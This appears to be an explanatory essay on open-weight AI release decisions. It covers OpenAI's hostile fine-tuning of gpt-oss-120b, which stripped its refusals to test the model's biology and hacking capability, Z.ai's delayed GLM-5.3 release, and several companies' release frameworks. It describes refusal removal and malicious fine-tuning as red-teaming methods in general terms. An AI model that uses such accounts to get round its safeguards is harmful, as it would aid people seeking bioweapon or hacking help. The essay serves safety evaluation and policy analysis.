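OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and published the weights in August. In between, Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

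The refusals were easy to remove. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and scored about as well as before on a general science test.

For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. They gave it four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks. Most of OpenAI's tests used harmless questions about the steps where people tend to get stuck. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then described the result of a particular mistake, and the model had to identify the mistake.

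The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. This gave them a rough idea of whether gpt-oss might reach that level. To see what the release would add to the models people could already download, they also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

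| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
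| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1; the other two not tested |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both failed every one without help | Not compared |

The altered model fell short of the expert benchmarks on both tests of laboratory errors, according to OpenAI's model card.

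For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 puzzles in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, but the extra training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A well-equipped attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

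The unaltered gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not improve its performance there. In biology, part of the altered model's improvement came from no longer refusing. A developer can therefore find that refusal matters a great deal for one kind of misuse and not at all for another.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either biology and chemistry or hacking. The company released only the original weights and described the hostile training in general terms, judging that the benefit of being open about the tests outweighed the help this gave attackers.

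OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training before comparing it with other open-weight models but did not give those models the same training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This makes the altered gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is a safer error than the reverse. The claim that a similar open-weight model already existed is based on a fairer comparison, between the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser and the other models as released.

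That claim was true of most but not all of the tests. On the unpublished procedures, gpt-oss did clearly better than the other three even before its extra training. Someone planning harm can use a different model for each step of a project, so a new model that is best at one difficult step can add to the danger even if it is no better on average.

Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR (2025) describes its role as deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether the release was a good idea. A non-disclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request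 but says its conclusions did not change.

METR was broadly satisfied with how OpenAI had responded to its urgent recommendations, except that OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for the High level in biology and chemistry or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI said it had set them in advance. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

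### Z.ai's delay and releases without such tests

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company had expected. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings during that time. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.3* (2026).

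Z.ai described the delay as two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives only capability scores, with no results from the safety evaluation and no test of a version without refusals. A reader also can't tell from the card what result would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights for longer.

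The card does let readers compare the model with others that were already available. Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, scored 32.2% on the test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. OpenAI could argue that people could already download a model about as capable as gpt-oss, but on these figures Z.ai could not make that argument about GLM-5.3's ability to develop attacks.

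Delaying the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks could not make refusals much of a barrier in a model that anyone can alter. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, wrote a month later that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The delay could still help defenders if they used it to find and fix flaws. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for more. But two weeks is a short time to write fixes and get people to install them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave the defenders it chose about four months to prepare before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

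During the delay, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. Most hobbyists cannot run a model that large, and the full GLM-5.3 is larger still, with 753 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

GLM-5.3's licence allows people to fine-tune the model and use it commercially. Only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue have to pass a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement could influence the largest cloud companies, but it would not apply to a small start-up selling access to a version with refusals removed. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

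Other developers have published less. According to the Centre for Future Generations, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run tests they did not publish, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether they considered what their models could do without refusals.

### What the written rules require

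Rules on weight release use two kinds of test. A relative test measures how much a model adds to what people can already get. An absolute limit bars release above a certain level of danger, whatever other developers have done. Several sets of rules combine the two.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied to gpt-oss, sets absolute limits. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating a known biological threat. Uplift is measured against what novices could do without the model, so this limit stays fixed only if that baseline leaves out the latest AI models. Otherwise each new release makes the next one look less helpful. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after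 release.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta ruled out releasing a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, but it counted only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools. Tse and colleagues report that Meta acknowledged in its later Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release were underdeveloped.

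The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and links them to measures that protect a model's weights from theft. Publishing the weights would seem to defeat these measures, so the levels work much like a limit on open release. However, Google DeepMind added that its use of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

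The UK AI Security Institute's guidance of August 2025 sets no limit of either kind. It calls testing under hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. The institute's researchers consider two techniques especially important, which are filtering training data to reduce the risk and giving auditors full access to the model so they can measure the risk. They also list keeping a high-risk model closed as an option, but leave the developer to decide which models are high risk.

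Under European Union law, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, the provider of an open model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, protect it from intruders and report serious incidents. These duties do not limit what a provider may release. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Refusal removal barely changes what a model can do but may increase the danger it poses, so it is unclear whether someone who uploads models with refusals removed would take on these duties.

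The most detailed rules for open weights are in the 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai and the others for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may release the weights fully. The risk has to be acceptable for stripped and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or open it in stages.
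- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release because the model has crossed an absolute limit, for instance on help with biological weapons.

Under the framework, developers should also set lower limits for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because more people can misuse the open model and the developer can't intervene. The relative test mainly determines how much checking a model needs. A model that outperforms the best closed models needs outside audits and the most intensive testing, while one far behind them needs only a simple evaluation.

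The framework presents Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but Z.ai helped write the framework. The restrictions that define the yellow zone also stop working once the weights are public, as the framework acknowledges, and in Z.ai's case they lasted two weeks.

| Rules | Absolute limit | Relative test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High capability level | Added for gpt-oss, with more weight than before |
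| Meta, February 2025 | No release if the model significantly helps towards a catastrophe | Part of the limit: counts only what existing tools can't do |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability levels | Use of the measures may depend on other developers |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2025 | None | None |
| European Union, as summarised by Tse and colleagues | None; duties to test and report | None |
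| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | Red zone | Decides how much testing a model needs |

Apart from the EU duties, developers follow these rules voluntarily. The rules also rely heavily on judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall assessment of a model's capability, its likely misusers, the setting in which people use it and society's ability to cope, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

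### Comparing a model with those already available

The argument for the relative test is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, a misuser could have used Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, which did about as well on most of the biology tests, and everyone else would have lost the benefits of the release. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by how much a release changes risk compared with existing alternatives.

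Critics object that the comparison keeps changing. The Centre for Future Generations describes OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss as "based on a moving target", tied to the company's own framework, and made without external oversight. The criticism about oversight is a little harsh, since outsiders reviewed the method, but none of them had a say in the decision.

The baseline for judging gpt-oss's marginal risk rose while OpenAI was still testing the model. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Alibaba and Moonshot AI then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered model. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore add less to what was already available, even though the model itself was no safer.

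OpenAI was right to take those models into account when it estimated the effect of its own release. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Since 28 August 2026, any developer with a model about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 has been able to say truthfully that releasing it would add little risk, even if releasing GLM-5.3 was a serious mistake. A developer whose model is too dangerous to release today can also wait for a rival to release one first. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of small advances could otherwise reach a dangerous level.

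Models with similar test scores can also differ in access, because one that is smaller or cheaper to run can reach people who could not use the others. IT之家 reports that GLM-5.3 equals the best closed models of its class with fewer parameters and lower running costs. It presents this as an advantage for users, but the same advantage extends to people who misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone and left out factors such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.

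An absolute limit avoids these problems but has its own weakness. Once someone has released a model above the limit, a developer that withholds an equally capable one loses the benefits of release and prevents little misuse. Withholding it may still be worthwhile if it discourages others from going further, but that effect is much harder to measure.

An absolute limit is a better basis than a relative test for a rule that many developers will follow, since no single release can loosen it. A relative test is better for predicting what one release will change, and it is most useful for models clearly below the limit. For a fair comparison, the developer should remove the refusals from the rival models as well as its own. Developers should publish the limit before they run the tests, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has changed a secret limit.

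*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and the context of the release, not on precedent. A developer would have to show that its own model was safe enough instead of merely pointing to another company's release. That is difficult when nobody has a reliable way to keep refusals in place.

### When open weights could make people safer

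Both tests concern the harm a release could do. Some people argue that releasing weights can also reduce danger, and that for some models this benefit outweighs the added risk.

The argument is easiest to make for models whose dangerous abilities are modest. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open-weight models on their own computers and adapt them, and that some safety research requires direct access to the weights. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios, the company said it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 because leading American models had refused to help due to their safeguards.

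A more controversial version of the argument applies to models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Some people who worry mainly about humans losing control of much more powerful AI think releasing such models might be better on balance, though they accept that it could lead to many deaths. Their reasons are that outside researchers could study the models freely and the public would take the dangers of AI more seriously. They expect the balance to change for more capable models, for example once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

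This conclusion depends on uncertain judgements that the later danger is large, that research on open weights would reduce it by enough to outweigh the deaths, and that companies won't give researchers similar access in a safer way. If companies let vetted researchers study a model in a controlled setting, much of the research could go ahead without releasing the weights to everyone. The people who might die in an attack would also have had no say in the decision.

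The case for releasing weights is stronger for hacking than for biology, because defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, though this depends on whether they can fix the flaws quickly enough. Supporters also count refusal removal among the benefits, since researchers sometimes need a model that answers everything to study what it can do.
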